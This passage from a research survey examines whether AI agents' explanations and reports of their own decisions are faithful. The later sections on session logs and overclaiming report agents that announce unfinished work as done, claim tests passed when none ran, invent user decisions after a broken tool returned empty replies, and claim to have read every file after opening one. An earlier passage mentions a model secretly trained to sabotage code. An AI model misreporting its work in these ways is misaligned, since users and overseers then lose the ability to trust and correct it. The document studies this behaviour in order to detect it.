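Models sometimes recognize that a situation is artificial. Gema and colleagues found signs of this in up to 14% of one model's responses to explicit cues in the user's message. Excluding those responses barely changed the gap between messages and tools.

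The researchers asked their questions in the same conversation as the choice, or read reasoning the model wrote just before choosing. In most cases, the model could still read the planted cause. After three months, an agent may no longer have either the cause or the reasoning that followed from it. It then could not disclose the template, even if it would have done so on the day of the decision, so a low disclosure rate in June would not show whether the agent was concealing anything.

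## Tests that change the record or the case

The experiments with planted causes measure how often models disclose what influenced them, but the engineer wants to know about one explanation of one decision. The engineer can change the record and ask the June agent again, which tests whether its explanation depends on that evidence. The engineer can also change the situation the agent faced in March and have it choose again, which tests whether the stated reason mattered to the choice.

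### Two interventions on the PostgreSQL decision

Suppose the project folder contains a March note that gives transactions as the reason, and the June agent repeats that reason. The engineer copies the folder, edits the copy and asks the same question in fresh sessions.

| Change to the record | The agent's new answer | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the note | "The record does not say why." | The first answer depended on the note. |
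| Remove the note | "Transactions" | The agent is inferring the reason from the code, or guessing. |
| Remove the note and the code that uses transactions | "Transactions" | The agent is probably guessing. |
| Change the reason in the note to hosting price | "Hosting price" | The agent reports what the note says. |
| Change the reason in the note to hosting price | "Transactions" | The agent overlooks the note or overrides it. |
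| Remove an unrelated file | A different reason | The answers are unstable, so the other results mean less. |

The paired histories proposed earlier remove evidence in a similar way to grade whole systems, whereas here the aim is to examine a single answer. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) expresses an answer's dependence on a document as a counterfactual attribution score:

score = probability of the claim with the document present − probability of the claim with the document removed

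If the agent gives transactions as the reason in 95 of 100 sessions with the note and in 90 of 100 without it, the score is only 0.05. The agent may still have read the note, because the code could support the same reason. Removing both the note and the code would help settle this. If the agent still says "transactions" 85 times, it is mostly guessing, but if it says so only 10 times, the note and the code were each enough to support the answer.

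For the second intervention, the engineer restores the project as it was in March, changes one feature, and has the agent repeat the database choice many times.

| Change to the March case | The agent's usual choice | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| None | MongoDB | The rerun lacks something that mattered in March. |
| Remove the need for transactions | MongoDB | The need mattered. |
| Remove the need for transactions | PostgreSQL | The choice did not require that need. |
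| Remove the copied template | MongoDB | The template mattered, although the note leaves it out. |
| Remove either one alone, then both | PostgreSQL, then MongoDB | Either one was enough. |

An explanation can pass the first test and fail the second if the March note gives a reason that did not influence the choice.

### What a rerun requires

A rerun needs the model version that made the decision and the same inputs. If the provider has withdrawn that version, a newer model's choice is evidence mainly about the newer model. Version control can restore the code from March, but it may not restore the agent's instructions, the web pages it read, the results of its tool calls or its earlier reasoning. Testing the record is easier because it needs only the agent that gave the explanation in June.

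*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that the same model can give different outputs and explanations for identical inputs, and argues against treating single runs as definitive. Suppose the agent picks PostgreSQL 70% of the time whether or not the shop needs transactions. A single rerun without that need will still produce MongoDB 30% of the time, and the engineer could wrongly conclude that the need had decided the choice. The engineer should therefore compare rates over many runs and choose in advance which changes to test, since trying twenty changes will probably turn up one that seems to matter by chance.

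Nobody can rerun a decision that a human team made. For the commits and medical notes discussed earlier, only the first intervention is available.

### Citations attached after the answer

When an agent cites the March note, its answer may not have come from that note. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025) tests whether such citations can be trusted in retrieval-augmented generation, where a search program finds documents and a model uses them to write an answer with citations. The paper calls a citation faithful only if the cited document supports the claim and also influenced it. A model post-rationalizes when it answers from what it learned in training and then looks for a document that fits.

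The researchers used Command R+, a model Cohere trained to cite its sources, and questions people had typed into a search engine. The model first answered each question from five retrieved documents. The researchers then took a short phrase from the answer, typically about four tokens, added it to a document the model had not cited for that statement, and asked again. In one example, they added "Carl Weathers" to the end of a text about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address. When asked who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, the model named Weathers and cited the Nixon text along with two of the original documents.

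Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on four sets of questions. They also ran a control without the planted words and subtracted its citation rate.

| Document that received the planted words | Command R+ cited it | Qwen2.5-7B cited it, after subtracting the control |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved for the question but not cited | 57% (273 of 476) | 2.9% to 14.8% |
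| Cited for a different statement | 55% (290 of 525) | 10.6% to 19.7% |
| Retrieved for a different question | 12% (116 of 936) | 2.1% to 10.8% |

Wallat and colleagues report in their abstract that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness. The figure comes from one model and one version of the test, and it counts only cases in which the original statement reappeared in the new answer. It is also the share of altered documents that the model cited, not the share of its ordinary citations that were unfaithful. *The Deterministic Horizon* nevertheless repeats the 57% as a finding about current systems in general.

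Khan and Bhuyan's rates are probably lower partly because they allowed only one citation per sentence. Their model had to drop its original source to cite the altered one, whereas Command R+ could cite both. In one case, the Qwen model had cited an article about Heath Ledger for the statement that he played the Joker. After the researchers added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model cited the summary instead, although the article was still available.

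The control mattered most for documents that the researchers had selected because the model already cited them for another statement. If the researchers counted a citation anywhere in the new answer, the model cited all of these documents without the planted words and 79% to 90% of them with the planted words. The high rate with the planted words therefore doesn't show that those words caused the citations.

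Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other groups had trained from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct answers. None cited more faithfully, and one was 3.0 percentage points worse on one set of questions. The experiment would probably have detected a change of seven points or more.

Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that, once the words are in the document, a model that cites it may instead be following the instruction to answer from the passages. They did not check by hand how often this applies. Even so, an agent could cite a project file only because it contains the word "transactions", and an engineer who opened the file would find the word there.

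Removing the March note would alter the evidence that the model originally cited, which neither experiment did. Wallat and colleagues left that test for later because a model can switch from a document to its memory and still give the same answer, so nobody would see the switch from the outside. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) has begun to study how models generate citations internally.

### Editing one concept at a time

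The second intervention changes the case. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which GPT-3.5 compares two applicants for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman. Across 100 trials, the model preferred the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped only the genders, it preferred the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and personality, but never gender.

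Their method extends this comparison to every concept in a question. A second language model lists the concepts, suggests other values for each, and rewrites the question with one value changed or removed. The model under test answers each version several times and explains its answers. The researchers then calculate two numbers for each concept:

- The causal effect is the average of Σ p′(y) × ln(p′(y) ÷ p(y)) over the changed versions. Here p(y) is the probability of answer y to the original question, and p′(y) is its probability after the change. The effect is 0 if the answers stay the same.
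- The explanation-implied effect is the share of explanations that present the concept as an influence.

Faithfulness is the correlation between concepts' effects and their explanation-implied effects. It is close to 1 if explanations mention influential concepts often and unimportant ones rarely. In the nursing example, swapping the genders has an effect of about 0.42 (0.70 × ln(0.70 ÷ 0.26) + 0.30 × ln(0.30 ÷ 0.74)), but gender's explanation-implied effect is 0.

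The same calculation works for the choice of database. In this invented example, the agent chooses PostgreSQL in 90% of runs of the original March case.

| Concept removed from the case | PostgreSQL chosen afterwards | Causal effect | Explanations that mention the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied template | 20% | 1.36 | 0% |
| Need for transactions | 88% | 0.002 | 100% |
| Limit on hosting costs | 85% | 0.01 | 30% |

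The correlation is about −0.74, so the explanations tend to mention the concepts that mattered least. A correlation based on only three concepts is very imprecise, so Matton and colleagues pool information across many questions in a statistical model that assumes similar concepts have effects of similar size.

The study tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all now old models. On questions designed to reveal social bias, GPT-3.5, the oldest of the three, gave the most faithful explanations. Some explanations hid the influence of social bias, as earlier research had also reported, and others hid the influence of safety measures. On medical questions, the models made misleading claims about which evidence had influenced them.

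The method assumes that one concept can change while the rest of the case stays the same, which is doubtful for a shop. A business that takes payments and tracks stock but has no need for transactions would be strange, and the agent might react to that strangeness.

### Supplying what a rejected option lacked

People and models often justify a choice by pointing out what the alternative lacked. An agent might say it ruled out MongoDB because the manual did not mention transactions. *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (Rastogi, 2026) tests such statements by supplying the missing fact and asking the model to choose again.

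In one item, Llama 3.1 8B had to decide which of two films had the director who died later, with six films to choose from. It said it had ruled out *The Hole in the Wall* because the profile didn't mention the director's death. Rastogi added a sentence to that profile saying that the director had died in 2010, and the model switched to that film. The added sentence was false, but the test only required supplying the information the model had cited as missing. An unrelated sentence of similar length, about a season of Chilean football, did not change the choice. Adding either sentence to the profile of a film the model hadn't mentioned did not change it either.

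The overall results were less clear. With three models and four options per question, when the relevant and irrelevant sentences had different effects on the same item, the relevant sentence was 3.57 times as likely to be the one that moved the choice to the edited option (95% interval 1.54 to 8.26). This result did not recur with three other models. With the original models and six options, the difference was not statistically significant.

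The strongest result was unrelated to the stated reason. With six options, an irrelevant sentence changed the choice more often in the profile of the rejected option the model had named than in the profile of an option the model had not mentioned. Without this control, some of these changes could have looked like evidence that the stated reason mattered. Small measurement errors could also have changed the conclusions. An early version of Rastogi's program sometimes recorded a model's choice as the option it had just rejected, which would have produced six significant results instead of four.

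Some of the stated reasons could be checked without a rerun. In about 32% of the specific rejections, a stated reason was that the profile lacked something it actually contained. Similarly, an engineer could catch a false claim about MongoDB by checking the manual.

### Explanations that help predict behaviour

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion. They argue that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. If a model says it diagnosed heart disease because of the patient's age, an observer should expect a different answer for a much younger patient.

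A model first answers a question and explains the answer. A second model, the predictor, sees the question and the answer and predicts how the first will respond to a slightly different case. The predictor does this once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers then calculate the normalized simulatability gain:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without explanation) ÷ (1 − accuracy without explanation)

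If a predictor is right about 80 of 100 cases without explanations and 86 with them, the gain is (0.86 − 0.80) ÷ (1 − 0.80) = 0.30, meaning it makes 30% fewer errors with the explanations. A gain of 1 would mean perfect prediction, and a negative gain would mean the explanations made prediction worse.

The researchers tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of cases. The cases covered subjects such as heart disease, income, staff turnover and moral dilemmas. Most of the altered cases came from real data and differed from the original in at most two features. This avoids some of the oddities that can arise when a model edits the cases. When the researchers applied the method of Matton and colleagues to records about breast cancer, some of the results made no medical sense.

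Explanations from all 18 models raised accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, a gain of 11.0% to 36.5%. The gain varied by subject, from 6.0% for moral dilemmas to 42.8% for diabetes. This fits with *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024), which found that faithfulness depends heavily on the model and the task.

Random variation in the models' answers explains only part of the remaining error. For Qwen3-32B, a predictor that always chose the model's most likely answer would reach a gain of 77.8%, while the explanations produced a gain of 35.6%. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 91.0% and 34.9%.

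The same test identifies misleading explanations. In 5.8% to 15.1% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one moral dilemma, a car could continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, so that principle cannot have decided both cases.

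This approach provides more cases to examine than the hint experiments described earlier, because every model changes its answer when a relevant fact changes, while newer models follow misleading hints less often. The score measures an average gain, so a model that scores well may still give a false explanation of any particular decision.

### Access to causes or general knowledge

An explanation could help a predictor without reflecting how the model reached its answer, for example by containing sound medical knowledge that the model would apply to any similar patient. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer.

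| Model family | Gain from the model's own explanations | Gain from another model's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The models' own explanations were better in all five families, by statistically reliable margins. Mayne and colleagues attribute the advantage to privileged self-knowledge, information about a model that an outside observer lacks. Some of the advantage may come from the model's access to its own reasoning trace, but the Gemma models do not write such traces and still had a 1.7-point advantage.

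However, the table also shows that explanations from another model provided 88% to 95% of the gain, so most of the predictive value did not depend on anything private to the model that made the decision. Even the remaining advantage may not show that the model had access to the causes of a particular answer. A model that generally gives a lot of weight to age will probably mention age in its explanations and use it in similar cases, and it could do both without any information about how it reached the first answer.

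Mayne and colleagues did not report a useful control, in which the same model explains the answer in a fresh session, as though somebody else had given it. If those explanations predicted equally well, the advantage would come from the model's general tendencies. The June agent is in much the same position if it still runs on the March model. Its explanation may help the engineer predict which database the agent would choose for a similar shop, even if the explanation contains no information about what happened in March.

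Singh and colleagues found a similar problem in experiments that seemed to show that models can read their own activations. In one experiment, a model saw sentences with labels computed from its own activations, then had to predict the labels for new sentences. Simple classifiers that received only the input did at least as well, so the task could be solved by reading the sentences. In a related test, Singh and colleagues made the labels independent of the sentences' meaning, and the model's accuracy fell almost to chance.

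### Measurements of how a model reached its answer

Researchers with access to a model's activations can compare its explanation with the computation more directly. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the model estimated that the sum was near 92, another computed that its last digit was 5, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it said it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens, which is the method taught in schools. They traced the computation again with the follow-up question in mind and found the same two paths.

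The researchers suggest that the model learned to add by one process and learned to explain addition by another, from people's descriptions of how they add. Similarly, a model that explains a database choice with "Because we needed multi-row transactions" may have learned that explanation from how people explain such choices.

In a more encouraging case from the same paper, the model read about a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and had high blood pressure, a headache and abdominal pain. Asked which other symptom to check for, it suggested visual disturbances and explained that the case pointed to preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The question didn't contain that word, but internal patterns associated with preeclampsia were active before the model answered. When the researchers suppressed these patterns, the model suggested asking about decreased appetite, which fits a gallbladder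 or bile duct problem. Its stated reason had therefore influenced its original answer.

These are individual examples, and the method is limited because it replaces parts of the model with a more interpretable approximation. It gave the researchers satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Still, the two cases suggest that an explanation may be more accurate when the computation uses concepts the model can also put into words, such as a diagnosis.

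A model can also write its reasoning after it has effectively settled on an answer. *Inducing post-hoc chain-of-thought reasoning in LLMs on multiple-choice question answering tasks*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, examined three families of models. As a model reads each answer option, its activations already reflect how correct it takes that option to be. When the researchers altered this signal to favour a different option, the model wrote reasoning supporting it. The effect was less common on questions that required step-by-step mathematics.

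*Project Ariadne* (Khanzadeh, 2026) instead changed the written reasoning, reversing the first step written by an agent based on GPT-4o and letting the agent continue from there. The final answer stayed essentially the same in 77% of the 30 cases, but in only 20% of those involving mathematics. This is weak evidence that the written reasoning didn't determine the answer, because the sample is small and the agent often noticed the false step and corrected it. Thought Injection usually did change the result, perhaps because an instruction to leave out Einstein contradicts no fact, so the model had no error to correct.

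Both studies fit the earlier point that written reasoning is more informative when the model needs it to find the answer. If the choice of database was easy, even a comparison the agent wrote before choosing might only justify a preference it already had.

### Reports of internal states

Grounding, one of Lindsey's criteria for introspection, requires that a model's description of its internal state would have differed if the state had. In the experiment with the inserted word "bread", the models' answers about intent met this criterion, but their invented reasons need not have met it. In one case, the model began to justify the word, recognized that its story was bizarre and withdrew it.

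Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested detecting an injected thought separately from identifying it, in larger tests on Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. They added the internal pattern for one of 821 concepts and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. Qwen's results varied with where in the network they added the pattern. It reported an injection in up to 53.9% of its usable replies but named the right concept in at most 13.9%. Neither model reported an injection in the unaltered runs (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama).

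The wrong guesses had little to do with the concept. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses that named a specific concept, 74.8% were "apple". Llama's most common wrong guess was also "apple". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something unusual has happened without identifying it, and then fill in a common, concrete word. They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of people. Similarly, an agent could have some real information that a choice was unusual and still invent the reason for it.

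Such results depend heavily on the prompt. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), giving a 70-billion-parameter Llama model a document about introspection reduced its accuracy at detecting injections from 75.2% to 37.9%, while a similar document helped two Qwen models.

In 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude has a small set of internal patterns, called the J-space, that it can describe and use in deliberate reasoning, unlike most of its processing. Each pattern is linked to a word. If the finding holds more generally, a model might report a reason accurately when that reason is represented in the J-space and make one up when the cause lies outside it, as in the addition example.

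The patterns can also reveal influences that a model doesn't mention. Axios' *Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder* (2026) describes a model that Anthropic had secretly trained to sabotage code. Patterns for "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" appeared at the start of its ordinary coding responses. A similar measurement from March might have shown whether the agent was considering transactions when it chose PostgreSQL. But agents don't normally save their activations, so an investigator would have to rerun the decision on the same model with the same inputs. Anyone with enough computing power can do this if the model's weights are public, but usually only the company that runs a commercial model can do it for that model.

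## What logs of real agent sessions show

Few engineers can read a model's activations or rerun an old decision, but many have a log. The software that connects a coding agent to its tools records which files the agent opens, which commands it runs and the results. The agent chooses these actions but does not write the log, so the log can contradict the agent's own account. In 2026, several research groups compared logs with agents' accounts, mostly the reports that agents write after finishing a task. The June agent may find such a report among the project's files and repeat any errors in it when explaining the decision to the engineer.

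Three of the four main studies use *SWE-chat* (2026), a growing collection of about 6,000 sessions with more than 63,000 user prompts and 355,000 tool calls. The sessions come from open-source developers who agreed to have their work with agents logged. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accounts for 83% of the sessions.

### How much of the work a report covers

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, examined 5,851 of these sessions. They split each agent's final report into claims and matched each claim to at most one action in the log. They then calculated how much of the log the report left out:

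omission = 1 − (actions that a claim refers to ÷ all actions in the log)

Over 5,115 sessions, reports left out an average of 90.6% of the agent's actions, so a report mentioned about one action in eleven. The researchers also gave a model only the report and asked it to list the kinds of action the agent had taken. These lists had an average F1 of 0.20 when compared with the log.

Length alone could explain much of both results. A typical session had 59 actions, and a typical report made four claims. Each claim can match only one action, so four claims can't bring omission below 0.93 (1 − 4/59). "I updated the tests" may truthfully cover ten edits, but it counts as one match. A list of four correct actions would have an F1 of 0.13 against a log of 59. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich accept that a report has to be shorter than its log. Their figures are weak evidence that agents hide their work,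 though they do give a good reason to keep the log.

Omission was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where a developer later changed or removed the agent's code, so a sparse report is a weak warning sign. It may also be all the engineer needs if one of its four claims gives the reason for the database. The study doesn't show how often that happens, because its categories for claims covered actions, outcomes and things the agent had not done, but not reasons.

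### Reports that resemble the plan

Agents often state a plan before they start. Lucy Suchman, who studied how people work with machines, argued in the 1980s that plans guide action only loosely and that people make their actions look planned afterwards. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tested whether agents' reports similarly make their actions look planned. They turned the plan, the log and the report into sequences of six types of action, such as "read", "write" and "execute". LCS is the length of the longest series of steps that two sequences share in the same order, with gaps allowed.

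- divergence = 1 − LCS(plan, log) ÷ steps in the plan
- repair = LCS(report, plan) ÷ steps in the report − LCS(report, log) ÷ steps in the report

Repair is positive when the report is closer to the plan than to what the agent did. Suppose the March agent plans to read the shop's settings, write the database tables and run the tests. It reads three files and writes the tables but never runs the tests, yet its report lists all three planned steps.

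| Record | Sequence |
|---|---|
| Plan | read, write, execute |
| Log | read, read, read, write |
| Report | read, write, execute |

The plan and the log share two steps, so divergence is 1 − 2/3 = 0.33. The plan contains all three of the report's steps and the log contains two of them, so repair is 1 − 0.67 = 0.33. If the agent had left the tests out of its report, both fractions would be 1 and repair would be 0.

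In the 2,327 sessions with all three records, the median repair was exactly 0 and only 38.7% of sessions had positive repair, so reports did not generally favour the plan. But repair tended to be higher when execution departed further from the plan. The rank correlation (Spearman's rho) was 0.55, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the two always rise together. Adjusting for the lengths of the three sequences hardly changed the result.

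Part of this correlation is built into the formulas. If the agent carries out every planned step in order, the log contains the whole plan. Any steps the report shares with the plan are then also in the log, so repair cannot be positive when divergence is 0.

Labelling errors could contribute too. The researchers' program classified plans and reports by their wording, but log entries by the tool and command. In one of the paper's examples, every "execute" entry in the log was a search through test files, which counts as "read" under the paper's own definitions. If an agent planned such a search, ran it and reported it accurately, the program could therefore label the plan and the report "read" but the log entry "execute". Divergence and repair would then both be 1, their highest value. Researchers could estimate the size of these effects by swapping in reports from other sessions, which would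 remove any real link between a report and its plan.

Some mismatches the researchers checked by hand are clearer. One agent reported that all tests passed when it had run none. Another reported creating a pull request, but the log contained only commands that inspected an earlier test run and read some files. If the March agent had skipped a planned speed comparison of two databases but falsely reported running it, that report could lead the June agent to explain that PostgreSQL had been faster.

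### False claims in finished reports

Yang and colleagues checked the content of reports more directly. They drew sessions at random from SWE-chat, took one report from each and compared its claims with the conversation and tool records up to that point. One researcher labelled the claims and another verified the labels. Of 435 reports, 162 (37.24%, 95% interval about 33% to 42%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, meaning one about the work that was false or that the records did not support. Of those 162 reports, 100 contained more than one.

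To find out what kinds of errors agents make, the researchers classified 339 claims from a separate collection of cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted the problem. They put a few of the claims in more than one category.

| Kind of problem | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 235 | An agent announced that a task was done after sending the code to the wrong place. |
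| Misreported observations | 45 | An agent reported 14 open tasks when there were ten. |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 | An agent presented a possible cause of a fault as the established one. |
| Misattributed evidence | 28 | An agent said a new fix was in a pull request that had been closed to changes for over an hour. |

A typical case of overstated success began when a user reported missing database tables. The agent added calls to a routine that was supposed to create them and wrote that this "ensures tables exist", but the user restarted the server and got the same errors. The routine had discarded every command it was meant to run because each one began with a comment.

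Only 25 of the 339 problems were unsupported causal explanations. The other 17 faulty explanations stated incorrect rules about how a tool behaves. The low count does not show that invented causes are rare, because a claim entered this collection only if the user objected and the agent gave way. Users have an obvious reason to object when a restart fails, but not when a false explanation comes with a working fix. The 37.24% comes from the random sample, but Yang and colleagues do not break it down by kind of problem.

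These 25 explanations are also about why software behaved as it did, not why an agent made a choice. The two questions are often related, though, because agents choose repairs based on what they think is wrong.

### An unproven cause of silence

One of the 25 cases concerns a desktop application that played no sound. Its code sent audio through two steps that adjusted the volume, then to a component called a media-stream destination. An audio player was supposed to play the resulting stream. An assessment the agent had delegated suggested that the destination might not be receiving any audio. In its final report, the agent dropped the "might" and wrote that the component produces a stream that "doesn't carry audio data", although nobody had tested the component separately.

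The agent also wrote replacement code, which built successfully. Later, sound returned when the program bypassed the whole processing chain. Neither result identifies the faulty part, because a rival explanation also fits both.

| Observation | If the destination is at fault | If a volume step is at fault |
|---|---|---|
| The application is silent. | Expected | Expected |
| The replacement code builds. | Expected | Expected |
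| Sound returns when the program bypasses the whole chain. | Expected | Expected |
| A possible further test connects the source directly to the destination. | Silence | Sound |

The first three observations fit both explanations about equally well (a likelihood ratio close to 1), so they are almost no evidence for the agent's explanation. Only the further test would distinguish between the two.

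Suppose someone asks months later why the team replaced the playback code. The report has good evidence that the agent thought the destination carried no audio, which may well be the true reason, but it doesn't have such evidence that the destination actually carried no audio. A later agent that reads the report could easily repeat the earlier agent's belief as fact, and an engineer might then avoid a component that was working all along.

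### An inference the detector rejected

Another agent reported that npm install, a command that installs JavaScript packages, had generated a file called package-lock.json. The command normally creates this file to record which versions it installed. According to the log, the file did not exist beforehand and the installation succeeded in the same folder, but the agent never checked for the file afterwards.

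The human annotators accepted the claim because creating the file is a normal side effect of the command. FaithDetector, the automatic checker that Yang and colleagues built, flagged it because nobody had confirmed that the file existed. The annotators' judgment is more sensible. If the command creates the file in, say, 99 out of 100 such cases, the inference is very strong, and checking the folder could add little.

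The claim about the audio component also went further than what the agent had observed, but its alternatives were much more plausible. The silence could have come from any part of the audio chain, whereas after a successful installation, only something unusual, such as a setting that turns the file off, would keep the file from appearing. Neither the strict nor the lenient entailment check described earlier would distinguish these two claims.

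### Why one checker did better than another

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had Claude Haiku 4.5 judge the claims that their simple matching rules could not settle. They then judged 99 of these claims by hand without seeing its verdicts. The model and the human coding agreed on 56% of them, with a kappa of 0.185. Most of the model's errors favoured the agent. It accepted 37 of the 63 claims that the human coding found unsupported and rejected seven of the 36 supported ones. The researchers therefore drew no conclusions from their overall estimate that 35.3% of claims were unsupported, which relied partly on the model's verdicts.

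FaithDetector uses a much newer model, GPT-6 Astra, with instructions based on the kinds of error in the admitted cases. Yang and colleagues compared it with the same model given only a one-sentence request to find unfaithful claims. FaithDetector caught 87.0% of the unfaithful claims, and 90.9% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. Its F1 was 88.9%, against 67.9% for the one-sentence request.

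| | Haiku judge | Plain request | FaithDetector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra |
| Evidence it received | A claim and the actions that might match it | The whole report and the records before it | The whole report and the records before it |
| Claims in the test | 99 that the rules could not settle | 2,356 from ordinary reports | 2,356 from ordinary reports |
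| Claims that people found unsupported | 64% | About 21% | About 21% |
| F1 on unsupported claims | 54% | 67.9% | 88.9% |
| Kappa | 0.185 | About 0.61 | About 0.86 |
| Probability of support after a pass, starting from 50% | 58% | 70% | 88% |

(The 54%, the 21%, the last two kappas and the bottom row follow from rates that the two papers report.)

The two right-hand columns use the same model, claims and labels, so the 21-point gap between them comes from FaithDetector's method. Yang and colleagues caution that their test does not show how much of the gap is due to the list of error types.

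The gap between the Haiku judge and FaithDetector is harder to interpret because nearly everything differs. Haiku 4.5 is a smaller, older model. It judged claims that the matching rules had failed to resolve, and the researchers sampled across its different verdicts, so the 99 claims were probably harder than average. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also labelled every claim as supported or unsupported, whereas Yang and colleagues left out claims that the records could not settle, which would have been among the hardest. FaithDetector may also have had an advantage because the same team defined the error types, labelled the claims and built the detector. The team acknowledges that its labels may share some of the detector's errors. A fair comparison would run both checkers on the same claims, with labels from a third group.

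So far, a pass from a judge like Haiku seems to be almost no evidence, while a pass from FaithDetector seems to be fairly good evidence. But neither study reports how its checker performs on causal claims specifically, and the lock-file case suggests FaithDetector could be too strict with reasonable inferences.

### A record of decisions that nobody made

A report is usually a message at the end of a session, but agents also write files that later agents treat as settled fact. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026) describes an agent whose task was to interview a user and record the answers in a decisions file. The tool for asking questions was broken and returned an empty reply to all sixteen. After each empty reply, the agent wrote in its reasoning that the user had made a specific choice. It then wrote a dozen product decisions into the file and committed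 it. The user, who had never seen a question, was confused, and the agent admitted that it had made up the decisions.

If the user had not noticed, this file would later have looked like the ideal March note, because it was specific, dated from the time of the decision, and was written to tell others what to do. A checker that compared the June agent's answer with the file would find that the file fully supported it. Only the sixteen empty replies in the tool log would show the error, so a team that keeps its notes but deletes its logs can no longer check the notes. The false reflections that Reflexion agents stored as memory had a similar effect within a single task.

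Transluce, a research organization that studies AI behaviour, classed this case as severe overselling. An agent oversells when its statements would lead a reasonable user to think the work is more complete or better verified than the evidence shows. Overselling is severe if it is blatant or has serious consequences. Claude Opus 5 applied these rules to real sessions, and a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had to argue against each severe verdict before deciding whether to uphold it. Severe overselling occurred in 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions and 0.1% of Transluce's own sessions. Yang and colleagues found a much higher rate, 37.24%, mainly because they used a lower threshold and counted any unfaithful claim, including a wrong number of open tasks.

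The instructions for Transluce's judge also include an example of an unsupported claim that does not count as overselling. An agent restored some missing lines in a settings file, ran the tests and reported the results accurately. It added, without evidence, that whoever removed the lines had assumed Claude would find the commands automatically. Transluce does not count this remark because it would not affect what a reasonable user did next.

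That is a defensible rule for measuring exaggerated success, but the remark is a small confabulation about the kind of question the engineer asks in June. The invented reason would matter if the team later had to decide whether to remove the lines again. The 1.8% is a poor measure of how often agents invent reasons, because the rules exclude inventions that seemed harmless at the time.

### Unread files in a controlled test

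It is often unclear how much an agent should have done in an ordinary session. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) therefore set five review tasks, each with a fixed list of files. The tasks included checking a payments program before release and vetting 240 mathematical proofs. The researchers ran 12 models up to 20 times per task, for 1,140 runs, and asked each agent to describe the scope of its review. A program then counted a file as read if the tool results contained at least one line found only in that file.

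Even by this generous standard, agents left at least one required file unread in 67.9% of runs. In those incomplete runs, they explicitly claimed a complete review 52.8% of the time, did not mention the gap 27.5% of the time, and admitted it only 19.6% of the time. One Claude Sonnet 5 agent opened a single proof and reported that it had read all 240 in full. All the files for each task fit in the commercial models' context windows, so lack of space does not explain their gaps.

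Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether each report had admitted the gap. When the researchers repeated this judgement eight times for every incomplete run, all eight verdicts agreed in 91.1% of cases. The judge was therefore consistent, but it could still have repeated the same mistake. The count of unread files does not depend on the judge.

The 67.9% should not be taken as a typical failure rate. Smyth and colleagues made the collections large and scattered because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, and developed the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus. Unlike the SWE-chat studies, the experiment has a known standard of completeness, so a program can detect false claims of full coverage without relying on a user to notice them.

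In a second experiment with six of the models, the researchers either required agents to share the work with helper agents or forbade it. With helpers, the number of incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195 out of 600, but agents were no more candid about the gaps that remained. The share of incomplete reviews that were misleading rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. The total number of misleading reviews still fell, from about 276 to 183, because fewer reviews were incomplete.

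An engineer who asks the June agent what it searched should therefore check its answer against the log. In the experiment, agents that claimed a complete review but left files unread missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that read at least part of every file.

A model can open the right file and still describe it inaccurately. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a flawed proof and asked it to approve or reject it. When the model approved the proof, its report described the flawed step as it would appear in the standard, correct argument. It also claimed that every step had a justification, although the flawed one had none. The researchers suggest that the model may have recognized a familiar argument and reconstructed it without checking the text, but they have not established this. An agent that reads a March note giving an odd reason for choosing PostgreSQL might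 likewise report the usual reason instead.

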